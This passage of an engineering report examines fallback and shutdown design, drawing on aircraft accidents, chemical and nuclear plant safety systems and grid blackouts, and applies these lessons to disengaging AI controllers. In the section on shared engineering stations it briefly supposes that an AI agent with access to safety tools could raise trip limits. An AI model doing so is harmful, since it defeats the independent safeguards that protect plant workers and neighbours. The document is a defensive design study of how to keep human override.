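| Normal | How hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes down | A rate of roll | Limits on pitch, bank, load, speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | As in normal law | A rate of roll | Fewer |
| Alternate 2 | As in normal law | Positions of the roll surfaces | Fewer |
| Direct | Positions of the control surfaces | Positions of the control surfaces | None |

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In normal law, the computers prevent this even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. In alternate and direct law, the pilots get only a stall warning.

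This arrangement keeps the aircraft flyable after failures that would otherwise disable its controls. It also gives the pilots more to do when they have less reliable information, because a loss of sensor data often triggers the change.

### Air France 447 and the unready pilot

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. BEA found that ice crystals had probably blocked the speed probes. Three independent measuring systems failed together because all three depended on probes in the same icy air. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate 2 law.

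The left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right display for 61 at most. If the copilots had kept the nose angle and engine thrust near normal, they would probably have had working instruments again within about a minute. Instead, the copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The climb, at up to 7,000 feet per minute, slowed the aircraft until it stalled near 38,000 feet. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, and all 228 people on board died.

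The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds, but most of that time was of little use. In less than a minute, the aircraft left the range in which it could fly normally. When the captain returned after about a minute and a half, it was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. BEA judged that soon after his return, only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered the aircraft.

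A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, yet neither copilot mentioned it. Several things made the situation harder to understand. The crew received no message that the airspeeds disagreed. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the display, disappeared and reappeared, and at times directed the pilot to raise the nose. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle of attack as invalid. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading recovered and the warning started again.

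Neither copilot had practised hand flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Modern airliners cruise on autopilot, so ordinary work provided no practice either. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had observed in 1983 that automation takes away the routine work that keeps an operator's skills fresh, but leaves the operator to handle the rare cases that the automation can't. More reliable automation makes this problem worse, because the operator takes over less often.

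BEA recommended that pilots regularly practice flying by hand near and in a stall, including at high altitude. This practice can restore handling skills, but BEA noted that pilots in a simulator more or less know which failure is coming, so they don't experience the same shock. It concluded that the industry's safety model assumed a crew would first steady the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the fault, but the crew on this flight did neither.

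A designer who names a person as the fallback therefore needs evidence that someone who has been watching a screen for hours can take over correctly, without warning, in the time available. For Air France 447, that time was well under a minute.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302 and the state left behind

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the automation that was endangering them. Their Boeing 737 MAX had taken off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Its software included MCAS, which moves the stabiliser to lower the nose when the measured angle of attack is too high. The stabiliser is the large horizontal surface on the tail that sets the aircraft's balance, or trim.

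According to the Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), the left angle-of-attack sensor failed shortly after take-off, and its reading reached 74.5 degrees while the right sensor showed about 15. MCAS used only the left sensor. Comparing the two would have revealed the fault, and switching MCAS off would have been an adequate response because the aircraft can fly without it.

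The table follows the stabiliser through the last four minutes. A position of 4 units is neutral, and lower numbers push the nose down.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects | 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS command, lasting 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second MCAS command, which the captain interrupts and trims against | 2.3 |
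| 05:40:38 | Crew cuts off the electric trim | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command, without effect | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Electric trim is back on; two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth MCAS command, lasting about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recordings end | |

The cutoff prevented the third command from moving the stabiliser. But the stabiliser stayed where MCAS and the captain's partial corrections had left it, and the aircraft still tended to pitch down. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* points out that the cutoff also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they could trim only by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer tried the wheel and reported that it was not working.

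The problem got worse as the aircraft sped up. The engines remained near take-off power, and the airspeed rose from 332 knots at the cutoff to about 367. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of speed, so the same deflection of the tail surfaces produced about 22% more force. The pilots pulled on the control columns with an average of 94 pounds (43 kg), but the captain said it was not enough. After two and a half minutes, the electric trim came back on, which also reactivated MCAS. Its fourth command put the aircraft into a dive that killed everyone on board.

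Investigators disagreed about how much the crew contributed, with BEA, which had assisted the inquiry, putting more weight on the crew's actions. According to AIN (2023), BEA believed that the crew used too little electric trim after the MCAS commands and did not reduce thrust when the speed became excessive, and that this combination made the forces on the column and the wheel unmanageable. Both accounts fit the same physical explanation. If the pilots had trimmed the stabiliser back to around 4.6 before cutting power to the electric trim, the aircraft would have been much easier to fly. But they had only 38 seconds between the first MCAS command and the cutoff, while dealing with false speed readings, a vibrating control column and ground-proximity alarms.

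Switching off a controller stops new commands but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. An emergency procedure for an AI controller therefore has to cover the steps by which the fallback restores a workable state, and their order. It should also leave the fallback able to control the actuators. The previous generation of the 737 had a switch that cut off only automatic trim commands, but on the MAX either of the two switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim.

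Boeing's redesign addresses the problem before anyone has to switch MCAS off. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It also cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column alone. In runtime assurance terms, the second change keeps the aircraft inside the pilots' recoverable set while the automation is still running.

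### Landing without a pilot

An automatic system can also replace the human fallback. Garmin's Autoland takes over a small aircraft when its pilot is incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, flies there, notifies air traffic control, lands and brakes to a halt. Unlike automatic ground collision avoidance on fighters, Autoland has to complete the flight. It is aviation's closest equivalent to a car's minimal risk manoeuvre.

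Garmin Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. McMillin (2025), in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*, reports that a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, the system activated by itself at 23,000 feet, where a pilot without oxygen can soon lose consciousness. The two pilots were conscious, but they chose to leave the system engaged and monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. The aircraft landed near Denver with nobody hurt. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control.

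The landing shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test, though the pilots might well have landed safely themselves. One success is also weak evidence about the failure rate. According to King Air Magazine, over 1,700 aircraft are equipped, so more evidence should accumulate, but real emergencies will be rare.

Autoland can take over when the pilot is lost, but it needs working engines, flight controls and sensors. A fault like the one on Air France 447 could deprive an automatic landing system of airspeed data, as it did the autopilot. A separate system of this kind would be a plausible fallback if people no longer trusted an AI pilot, provided that the AI could neither disengage it nor alter its data.

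### Drones that lose their link

A drone's remote pilot immediately loses control if the radio link fails, so the operator sets the drone's response before take-off. A small drone typically waits a short time for the link to return, climbs to a height that clears obstacles, flies back to its starting point and lands. It may instead circle, land where it is or finish its programmed route. EU rules require several classes of small drone to have a predictable way to recover the link or to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to other people.

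All of these responses depend on the onboard controller. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault kept it from returning to base as programmed. It flew about 23 miles into restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. Lost-link behaviour is therefore useful when an aircraft loses contact with its operator, but it is a poor safeguard when the onboard controller itself may be faulty.

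Flight termination covers that second case. A separate device cuts the motors and, on some drones, opens a parachute. This is one of the few ways to stop an aircraft in mid-air, and it is acceptable only because nobody is on board and the ground below may be empty. Without air resistance, a 10 kg drone falling from 100 metres would hit the ground with about 9,800 joules of energy. Under a parachute at 5 metres per second, it would hit with 125 joules. But the descent would take 20 seconds, and a wind of 10 metres per second would carry the drone 200 metres in that time. An operator must therefore keep the drone far enough from people to allow for this drift, and make sure that the flight software cannot block the termination command.

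### Learned components and the regulators

Regulators have started with AI that helps people and are moving towards AI that acts alone. EASA's scheme has three levels above simple information processing: assistance to a person, cooperation in which the AI acts under human oversight, and advanced automation with little or no human intervention. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to implement the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says the specifications prepare for the first two levels and cover models trained on fixed data. Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, and generative AI are to follow. A second proposal, due in 2026, would add the framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

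EASA then published a draft concept paper in June 2026 that adds reinforcement learning and the third level, including operations with no human present. The draft, which was open for comment until August, is guidance for future rules and does not permit a learned model to fly an airliner. In the meantime, a regulator can write requirements for a single design, called special conditions. EASA was already using them to apply its AI guidance to certification projects in 2023.

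Under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA would take a similarly gradual approach, starting with uses where a failure has minor consequences and gaining experience before moving to more critical ones. The roadmap also distinguishes models that developers freeze before installation from models that keep learning in service. This matters for flight control because a model that changes after approval is no longer the one the regulator examined.

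EASA holds that AI must not lower the existing level of safety, so a learned component whose error could be catastrophic must still meet the one-in-a-billion target. The manufacturer's safety case is easier to make if the component only advises, or if a conventional system can take over in time. If the backup is a pilot instead, EASA advises authorities to ask whether the pilot's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

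## Chemical and nuclear plants with independent shutdown systems

Operators can stop a chemical plant, unlike an aircraft in flight, but its most dangerous part, the reaction, may continue. If they close a reactor's feed valve, the chemicals already inside keep reacting and giving off heat. If they also stop the pumps, they may cut off the cooling water. Many hazardous plants therefore have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state when it crosses a limit.

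### Heat made and heat removed

As a rule of thumb, the rate of a chemical reaction, and with it the heat output, doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature, according to *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE. Cooling increases much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and its coolant. A runaway begins when the reaction makes more heat than the cooling removes.

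A hypothetical mixture at 400 K (127 °C) produces 10 watts of heat per kilogram. Coolant at 390 K removes 1 W/kg for each degree of temperature difference between them, so heat removal balances heat production. The reaction's activation energy, which determines how strongly its rate depends on temperature, is 100 kJ/mol.

| Reactor temperature | Heat made | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 K | 10 W/kg | 10 W/kg |
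| 405 K | 14.5 W/kg | 15 W/kg |
| 410 K | 21 W/kg | 20 W/kg |
| 420 K | 42 W/kg | 30 W/kg |
| 430 K | 81 W/kg | 40 W/kg |

A rise to 405 K corrects itself, because the cooling removes slightly more heat than the reaction makes. Above about 408 K the temperature keeps climbing even though the cooling works perfectly. In fallback-controller terms, 408 K is the edge of the recoverable set.

### The time left after cooling fails

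In a reactor larger than about a cubic metre, so little heat escapes without active cooling that engineers can ignore it, according to Dien, Fierz and colleagues (1994), in *The Thermal Risk of Autocatalytic Decompositions*. IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives a formula for how long a runaway then takes to develop:

t = c_p R T₀² / (q₀ E)

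Here *c_p* is the mixture's heat capacity, *R* the gas constant, *T₀* the starting temperature, *q₀* the heat output at that temperature and *E* the activation energy. With a heat capacity of 2,000 J/kg K, the example gives

t = 2,000 × 8.314 × 400² / (10 × 100,000) ≈ 2,660 s

or about 44 minutes. The mixture at first warms by only 0.3 degrees a minute, which may not look alarming. It is about 15 degrees hotter after 30 minutes, 31 degrees hotter after 40 and 65 degrees hotter after 44.

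The operators have much less than 44 minutes to restore the cooling. The mixture passes 408 K after about 20 minutes, and from then on the original cooling system can't bring the temperature back down. IChemE calls this limit the time of no return. If the same mixture started hotter, at 420 K, it would run away in less than 12 minutes.

Closing the feed valve limits the damage less if unreacted chemicals have built up in the reactor, because they can keep reacting and heating the mixture. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, defines a standard measure of this hazard as the temperature that the reactor can reach after a cooling failure if the feed stops immediately. If the complete reaction would heat the mixture by 150 degrees and 30% of the material has yet to react, the temperature can still rise by 45 degrees, which may be enough to start a more violent decomposition.

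Some decompositions give almost no warning because they are autocatalytic, meaning that their products speed up the reaction. Dien and colleagues explain that the temperature can stay level for a long time after the cooling fails and then rise sharply, so a temperature alarm may come too late. They heated samples of one such substance, 2,4-dinitrophenol, cooled them and heated them again. The total heating time before decomposition accelerated was nearly the same as without the break, because the catalyst remained after cooling. A residue left in a vessel between batches can therefore leave less time to act in the next one.

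Stopping a powder drier can also create a hazard. HSE warns that the drier's insulation may hold heat long after shutdown, and that leftover powder may then start to decompose.

### Decay heat in a nuclear reactor

In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing control rods above the core. If the current fails, the rods drop in and fission almost stops within seconds. But the radioactive products of earlier fission keep decaying and giving off heat, which the control rods can't stop.

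The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published an approximation for this decay heat in 1948. For a reactor that has run for a year, the approximation gives about 6% of full power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour, 0.4% after a day and 0.2% after a week. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, the decay heat after a day is still about 12 megawatts, enough to boil away about 19 tonnes of water an hour.

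At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then flooded most of the emergency power supplies, cooling failed, and all three cores melted. A safe state for a reactor must therefore include a way to remove heat for days or longer, using equipment that can survive whatever caused the shutdown.

### Crosby, where the plant had already stopped

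Arkema's plant at Crosby, Texas, made organic peroxides, some of which decompose and burn unless they stay refrigerated. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018) describes what happened there during Hurricane Harvey. Arkema halted production on 25 August 2017, and the fire began six days later in a trailer of finished product.

The warehouses kept the peroxides as cold as −29 °C, and the company had four layers of protection against warming: redundant refrigeration, emergency generators, liquid nitrogen and refrigerated trailers. If each layer failed independently one time in ten, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. The floodwater disabled all four layers. It reached the main transformers at about 2 a.m. on 28 August. The generators started automatically, but the rising water forced workers to switch them off.

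Workers moved more than 350,000 pounds (160 tonnes) of peroxides into nine trailers, but could not move three of them to higher ground. Those three burned first, and emergency crews deliberately burned the other six on 3 September. Twenty-one people sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes, and more than 200 residents could not go home for a week. Long-serving employees could recall no more than two feet of floodwater on the site, but Harvey brought more than five feet to some areas. The plant's insurer had reported the flood risk a year earlier.

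The trailers also show that a working sensor may not measure what responders need to know. CSB notes that three trailers could not transmit any temperatures, while the others reported the temperature of the air inside, not of the peroxides. Responders couldn't tell from these readings whether the peroxides were decomposing.

### Sensor, logic and valve

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. These systems perform one or more safety functions, each with a sensor, a logic solver and a final element, usually a valve. Engineers specify in advance which measurement triggers each function, what the function does and which safe state it must reach.

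For the example reactor, the function could trip at 404 K. When the sensor reading crosses that limit, the logic solver cuts the signal to two valves. Springs then close the feed valve and open an emergency cooling valve. Cutting all the power would be the wrong action here because it would also stop the stirrer, and unstirred liquid would pass its heat to the cooled wall much more slowly.

The standard also uses process safety time, the interval between a failure and the harm it causes if the safety function does nothing. In the example, this is 44 minutes if harm begins at runaway. An action that relies on ordinary cooling must take effect within 20 minutes, but the mixture takes 11 or 12 minutes to reach the trip temperature. That leaves about 8 minutes for the sensor to register the rise, the valves to move and cold water to reach the vessel. Adding a chemical that stops the reaction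 might work later, but only if the stirrer can mix it in.

For a safety function needed less than about once a year, engineers set the Safety Integrity Level by the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
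| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The probability of failure depends heavily on how often the valve is tested, because one that has stood open for years may have seized without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a rate *λ* and engineers test at intervals *T*, the average probability of failure is roughly *λT*/2. A valve that develops such a fault once in 100 years has a probability of 0.005 (level 2) if tested yearly, but 0.02 (only level 1) if tested every four years.

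### What independence buys

The basic process control system keeps temperatures, flows and levels at their set points from day to day. Suppose that it fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, and that the safety system fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the plant suffers a hazardous event at a rate of

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

or once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that one control failure in ten also disables the safety system:

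0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.011 per year

That is once in 92 years. The table adds a safety system that is ten times as reliable.

| Control failures that also disable the safety system | Years between events, safety system fails 1 in 100 | Years between events, safety system fails 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 503 | 910 |
| 10% | 92 | 99 |
| All | 10 | 10 |

Once the two systems share a tenth of their failures, making the safety system much more reliable hardly helps. Copies of an aircraft's flight computer can likewise fail together if they share a design error.

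As in a Simplex system, engineers can verify an independent safety system without verifying the AI model that runs the process. They still have to know how often the model will put the process in danger. If an AI that runs the process closer to its limits raises demands on the safety system from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, hazardous events become five times as frequent with the same safety system.

Canada's CANDU reactors have two independent shutdown systems, each with its own sensors and logic. One drops rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid.

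### Shared sensors, networks and engineering stations

Sensors are the easiest part for a controller and a safety system to share, and among the riskiest. If both read a level gauge that has stuck at half full, the controller keeps filling the tank and the safety system detects nothing wrong. A separate sensor helps only if someone makes sure it works. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a tank's gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in, and the alarms that depended on it did not sound. The tank had a separate high-level switch, but that also failed, and the petrol overflowed and its vapour exploded.

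A shared network can carry a fault or an intruder from the control system to the safety system. Another route is the engineering station, the computer on which engineers write the safety logic and set the trip limits. Anyone who controls it may be able to raise a limit while every sensor and valve still passes its test. An AI agent with access to both control and safety engineering tools could do the same, so an operator could not treat the safety system as independent of the agent.

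In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware that researchers later named Triton. Some of the controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the process down, and the shutdown led investigators to the intrusion. The attack showed that outsiders can reach a safety system through a plant's networks, which is a good reason to use protections that software cannot override, such as a physical key on the controller that blocks program changes, or a link that lets data out but no commands in.

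### The case for integrated systems

Some plants buy their control and safety systems as one integrated product, with common displays and engineering software. Operators can then see on one screen why a trip happened, and engineers learn one set of tools. Nobody has to build and maintain a translation link between two manufacturers' equipment, where mistakes can also cause accidents.

Suppose that integrating the control and safety systems halves the rate of dangerous control failures, from 0.1 to 0.05 a year. The plant is then as safe as it would be with two fully independent systems only if no more than about 1% of the remaining control failures also disable the safety system. Shared displays may well meet that condition if they only read from the safety system. Shared sensors or processors probably would not, and a shared engineering station needs strict limits on who can change the safety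 logic. IEC 61511 allows some sharing but expects the designer to show that a control failure will not compromise the safety function.

### Trips and restarts

A trip itself disturbs the plant. Hot equipment cools and contracts, gas that has nowhere to go may have to be burned in a flare, and neighbouring units lose their supply of material or steam. Designers often install three sensors and require two to agree before a trip, so that one faulty sensor can't cause a shutdown or prevent one.

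After a shutdown, the plant must restart, passing through temperatures and pressures that are rare in normal operation. Liquefied natural gas plants, which cool gas to about −162 °C, must cool down slowly to avoid thermal shock and restart their production lines one after another, as Claims Journal's *13 Dead, Dozens Injured, After Blast During Restart* (2026) explains.

An explosion at Barzan, a plant in Qatar that supplies gas by pipeline, killed 13 people and injured 66. Gas Processing News' *13 dead, dozens injured, after blast inside Qatar's Ras Laffan complex* (2026) reports that the plant had produced nothing since December 2025 because of urgent maintenance, and that the explosion came about a day after the first restart. The authorities called it a technical accident. QatarEnergy was only beginning its investigation, and the timing alone does not establish that the restart caused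 the explosion.

If operators had to initiate a full trip whenever they distrusted an AI controller, they would face these risks every time and might hesitate to act on a suspicion. They need a milder option that withdraws the AI's control authority while the ordinary control system keeps the process steady and the safety system stays armed.

### AI in working plants

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR tested such an arrangement in 2022. According to Yokogawa (2022), a reinforcement-learning model controlled a distillation column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February. The column separated two substances with similar boiling points. Operators had been running it by hand because conventional controllers could not balance product quality, liquid level and the use of waste heat, especially when rain or snow changed the air temperature.

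The model controlled a small part of the plant. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, produced with Yokogawa's support, says that operators had previously adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. The developers first trained the model on a simulator. For the next six months, it only made recommendations, which operators entered themselves if they agreed. When it took direct control, fixed rules limited its commands. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which automatically block unsafe actions, remained active, and the test ran alongside the plant's emergency shutoff and fire protection systems.

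The system had controlled the column for almost a year when the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). Control Global reports that it has now run for more than four years without model-related problems and cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. These are the companies' own figures. They are good evidence that a learned model can run one well-chosen unit for years, but because they include no model failures, they show little about how well the plant would cope with one.

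Operators can disengage the model and return to conventional control, which used to mean a person adjusting these two valves every 15 minutes. The slow pace makes the handover fairly easy, since a competent operator has minutes to work out what the column needs. But after four years, some staff may have little experience making these adjustments, and the operator's first adjustment may have to correct the model's last one.

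Later deployments give AI a larger role. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated agents that directly control the unit where a liquid amine absorbs acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa connected the agents to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still apply. Initial results showed that amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by about 5%, with far fewer manual interventions.

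The AI agents in Honeywell's Experion Cognition go beyond routine optimisation and act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations (Honeywell, 2026). Honeywell announced the platform in June after a live proof of concept at Borouge International's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. In several pilots, it made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms. Honeywell did not describe in the announcement how operators would disengage the agents or which safety systems the agents cannot access. Both details matter more here than at the Japanese column, because an operator who disengages an agent during an upset takes over a process that is already leaving its normal range. Honeywell also promotes the platform as a way for less experienced operators to run plants, and these operators would have to take over if the agents were disengaged.

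At Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, Evonik uses AI only to advise operators. Its COMPAS models, trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios, recommend efficient settings, and the operator decides whether to use them. Steam use per unit of product fell by around 6% in the first applications. If COMPAS stops, every valve still has its controller, but operators who have come to rely on the recommendations might choose worse settings.

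### Proving that the plant can run without the AI

One proposal from AI safety discussions would require plants to prove they can run without their AI for a set period, such as 72 hours. Written procedures would list the triggers for disengaging the AI, including corrupted sensor data, oscillations after its commands and a process nearing a trip limit. An operator at the console could disengage it on suspicion alone, without waiting for its developers. The plant would measure how long staff took to reach stable manual control. When the AI returned, it would at first only advise.

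The proposal is based on an analogy with pilots' fading manual skills and on an imagined exercise, not on measurements from chemical plants. The analogy is plausible, and a drill would test it directly. A 72-hour drill would also involve several shifts, so a plant could not pass by rostering its most experienced crew.

Each unit needs its own target for reaching stable manual control, based on its process safety time. The proposal gives 30 minutes as an example. That may be ample for a distillation column, but the example reactor passes its point of no return 20 minutes after losing its cooling. Where people cannot meet the target, an automatic fallback has to take over. The drill can itself upset the process, so crews should practise on a simulator first and then on the real unit in calm conditions, with enough experienced staff present to take over.

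## Power grids where automatic disconnection spreads a failure

Most of the danger from a chemical plant trip stays within the plant, but when a power station trips, other stations have to make up the lost power at once, and they may trip too if they can't.

A power grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to produce what customers use at every moment. Any mismatch changes the frequency, the number of cycles that the alternating current completes each second. The normal value is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, explains in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) that frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand.

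### Inertia and the speed of a fall

The heavy rotors of conventional generators turn in step with the grid. After a power station disconnects, the remaining rotors cover the gap from the energy of their own rotation, and they slow down as they lose it. Engineers describe this store with an inertia constant *H*, the number of seconds for which the rotors' energy could supply the generators' full rated output. If *S* is the rated capacity, *f₀* the normal frequency and *ΔP* the power lost, the frequency at first changes at

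df/dt = −ΔP f₀ / (2HS)

Suppose that a 50 Hz grid with a capacity of 30,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equivalent to megawatts) and an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 2,000 MW:

df/dt = −(2,000 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 30,000) ≈ −0.42 Hz per second

If nothing else responds, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in about 2.4 seconds. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries feed the grid through electronic converters, which usually add little inertia, so the same loss makes the frequency fall faster as they replace conventional generators. The last column of the table gives the loss that would make the frequency fall by 0.125 Hz per second, a rate at which some older British generators disconnect.

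| Inertia constant | Rate of fall after losing 2,000 MW | Time to reach 49 Hz | Loss that causes a fall of 0.125 Hz/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 0.28 Hz/s | 3.6 s | 900 MW |
| 4 s | 0.42 Hz/s | 2.4 s | 600 MW |
| 2 s | 0.83 Hz/s | 1.2 s | 300 MW |

Grid operators pay for some generators and batteries to raise their output automatically when the frequency drops. These reserves must act within seconds, too fast for a person in a control room to direct them.

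### Disconnection, load shedding and black start

Abnormal frequency or voltage can damage a generator. A large steam turbine's blades, for example, may vibrate destructively at the wrong speed. Each generator therefore has protective relays, which measure the conditions at its connection and open a circuit breaker if those readings cross a limit. Disconnection is a safe state for the generator, but it removes more supply from the grid when supply is already short.

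Grid rules therefore require generators to stay connected through short disturbances, which is called ride-through. A lightning strike on a transmission line may lower the voltage for less than a tenth of a second before breakers isolate the line, and a generator that disconnects every time this happens is of little use to the grid.

If the reserves run out, the grid sheds load. Relays at substations cut off blocks of customers in stages as the frequency falls, to keep the rest supplied. In Britain, the first stage starts at 48.8 Hz and disconnects about 5% of demand.

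If that fails too, the whole grid may go dark. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and fans before they can generate any, so operators begin the restart, called a black start, with the few that can start without outside power. These are often hydroelectric plants or stations with diesel generators. Operators use them to energise nearby lines, start other stations and reconnect customers in small blocks, keeping supply and demand balanced in each powered area as it grows. A stopped grid is not in a safe state, because hospitals, water pumps and traffic signals depend on it, and backup supplies eventually run out.

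### Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's protection system cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, but generators were already disconnecting from the grid. Ofgem gives the sequence as follows.

| Time after the strike | Event | Generation lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | 150 MW of small generators trip, the Hornsea 1 wind farm drops 737 MW and a steam turbine at the Little Barford power station drops 244 MW | Over 1,130 MW |
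| Moments later | The frequency falls faster than 0.125 Hz per second, and another 350 to 430 MW of small generators trip | About 1,500 MW |
| 25 seconds | Reserves stop the fall at 49.1 Hz | |
| About 1 minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down (210 MW), and output falls by a further 200 MW at 49 Hz | At least 1,990 MW |
| Shortly afterwards | The frequency drops below 48.8 Hz, and load shedding disconnects 892 MW of demand | |
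| 5 minutes | The frequency is back at 50 Hz | |

The system operator held enough reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW, and the loss of the two large stations nearly used that up in the first second. Older small generators then made the shortage worse. Their relays disconnect them when the grid frequency changes quickly, because this can mean that a generator has become isolated from the main grid and could endanger the local network. That afternoon, a national power shortage changed the frequency fast enough to trigger the relays, even though the generators were not isolated. Current News reports Ofgem's estimate that small generators accounted for 1,300 to 1,500 MW of the losses over the whole event, about as much as Hornsea and Little Barford together.

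Load shedding worked, although about 550 MW of additional small generation seems to have gone offline at the same moment, for reasons Ofgem could not establish. About 1.15 million customers lost power, and all had it back within 45 minutes.

Rail passengers waited longer because 29 trains of two related models shut themselves down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, although the railway's standard allows supply down to 47 Hz. Drivers could restart some of them, but 22 stayed locked out until a technician arrived. Each shutdown protected the train's equipment from an unusual supply, but the stopped trains blocked the lines into two major London stations, and operators cancelled 371 services in full.

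### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people and spread through changes in voltage rather than frequency. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first of its kind in *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Long transmission lines produce reactive power when they carry little current, and this raises the voltage. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, and so can coils called shunt reactors. When a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises. If the voltage then exceeds another generator's limit, that generator also disconnects and the voltage rises further.

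POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that power and voltage swung back and forth across parts of the grid twice in the half hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also lightened the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts (kV) on lines designed for 400, but then it began to climb. Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and some small ones disconnected or reduced their output.

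The main events come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), with the times of the later disconnections from Modern Power Systems.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, with a loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to trip, with a loss of 928 MW |
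| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, trips |

The loss of synchronism came 22 seconds after the Granada trip. Spanish operators still had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but had to connect them by hand. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had switched some reactors off minutes earlier, when the swings briefly pulled the voltage down.

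The solar and wind plants could have helped limit the voltage rise, but most of them ran at a fixed power factor, which ties a plant's reactive power to its output. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power when producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 when producing 50 MW, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs it to absorb more. Spanish rules at the time required the plants to work this way. Several conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

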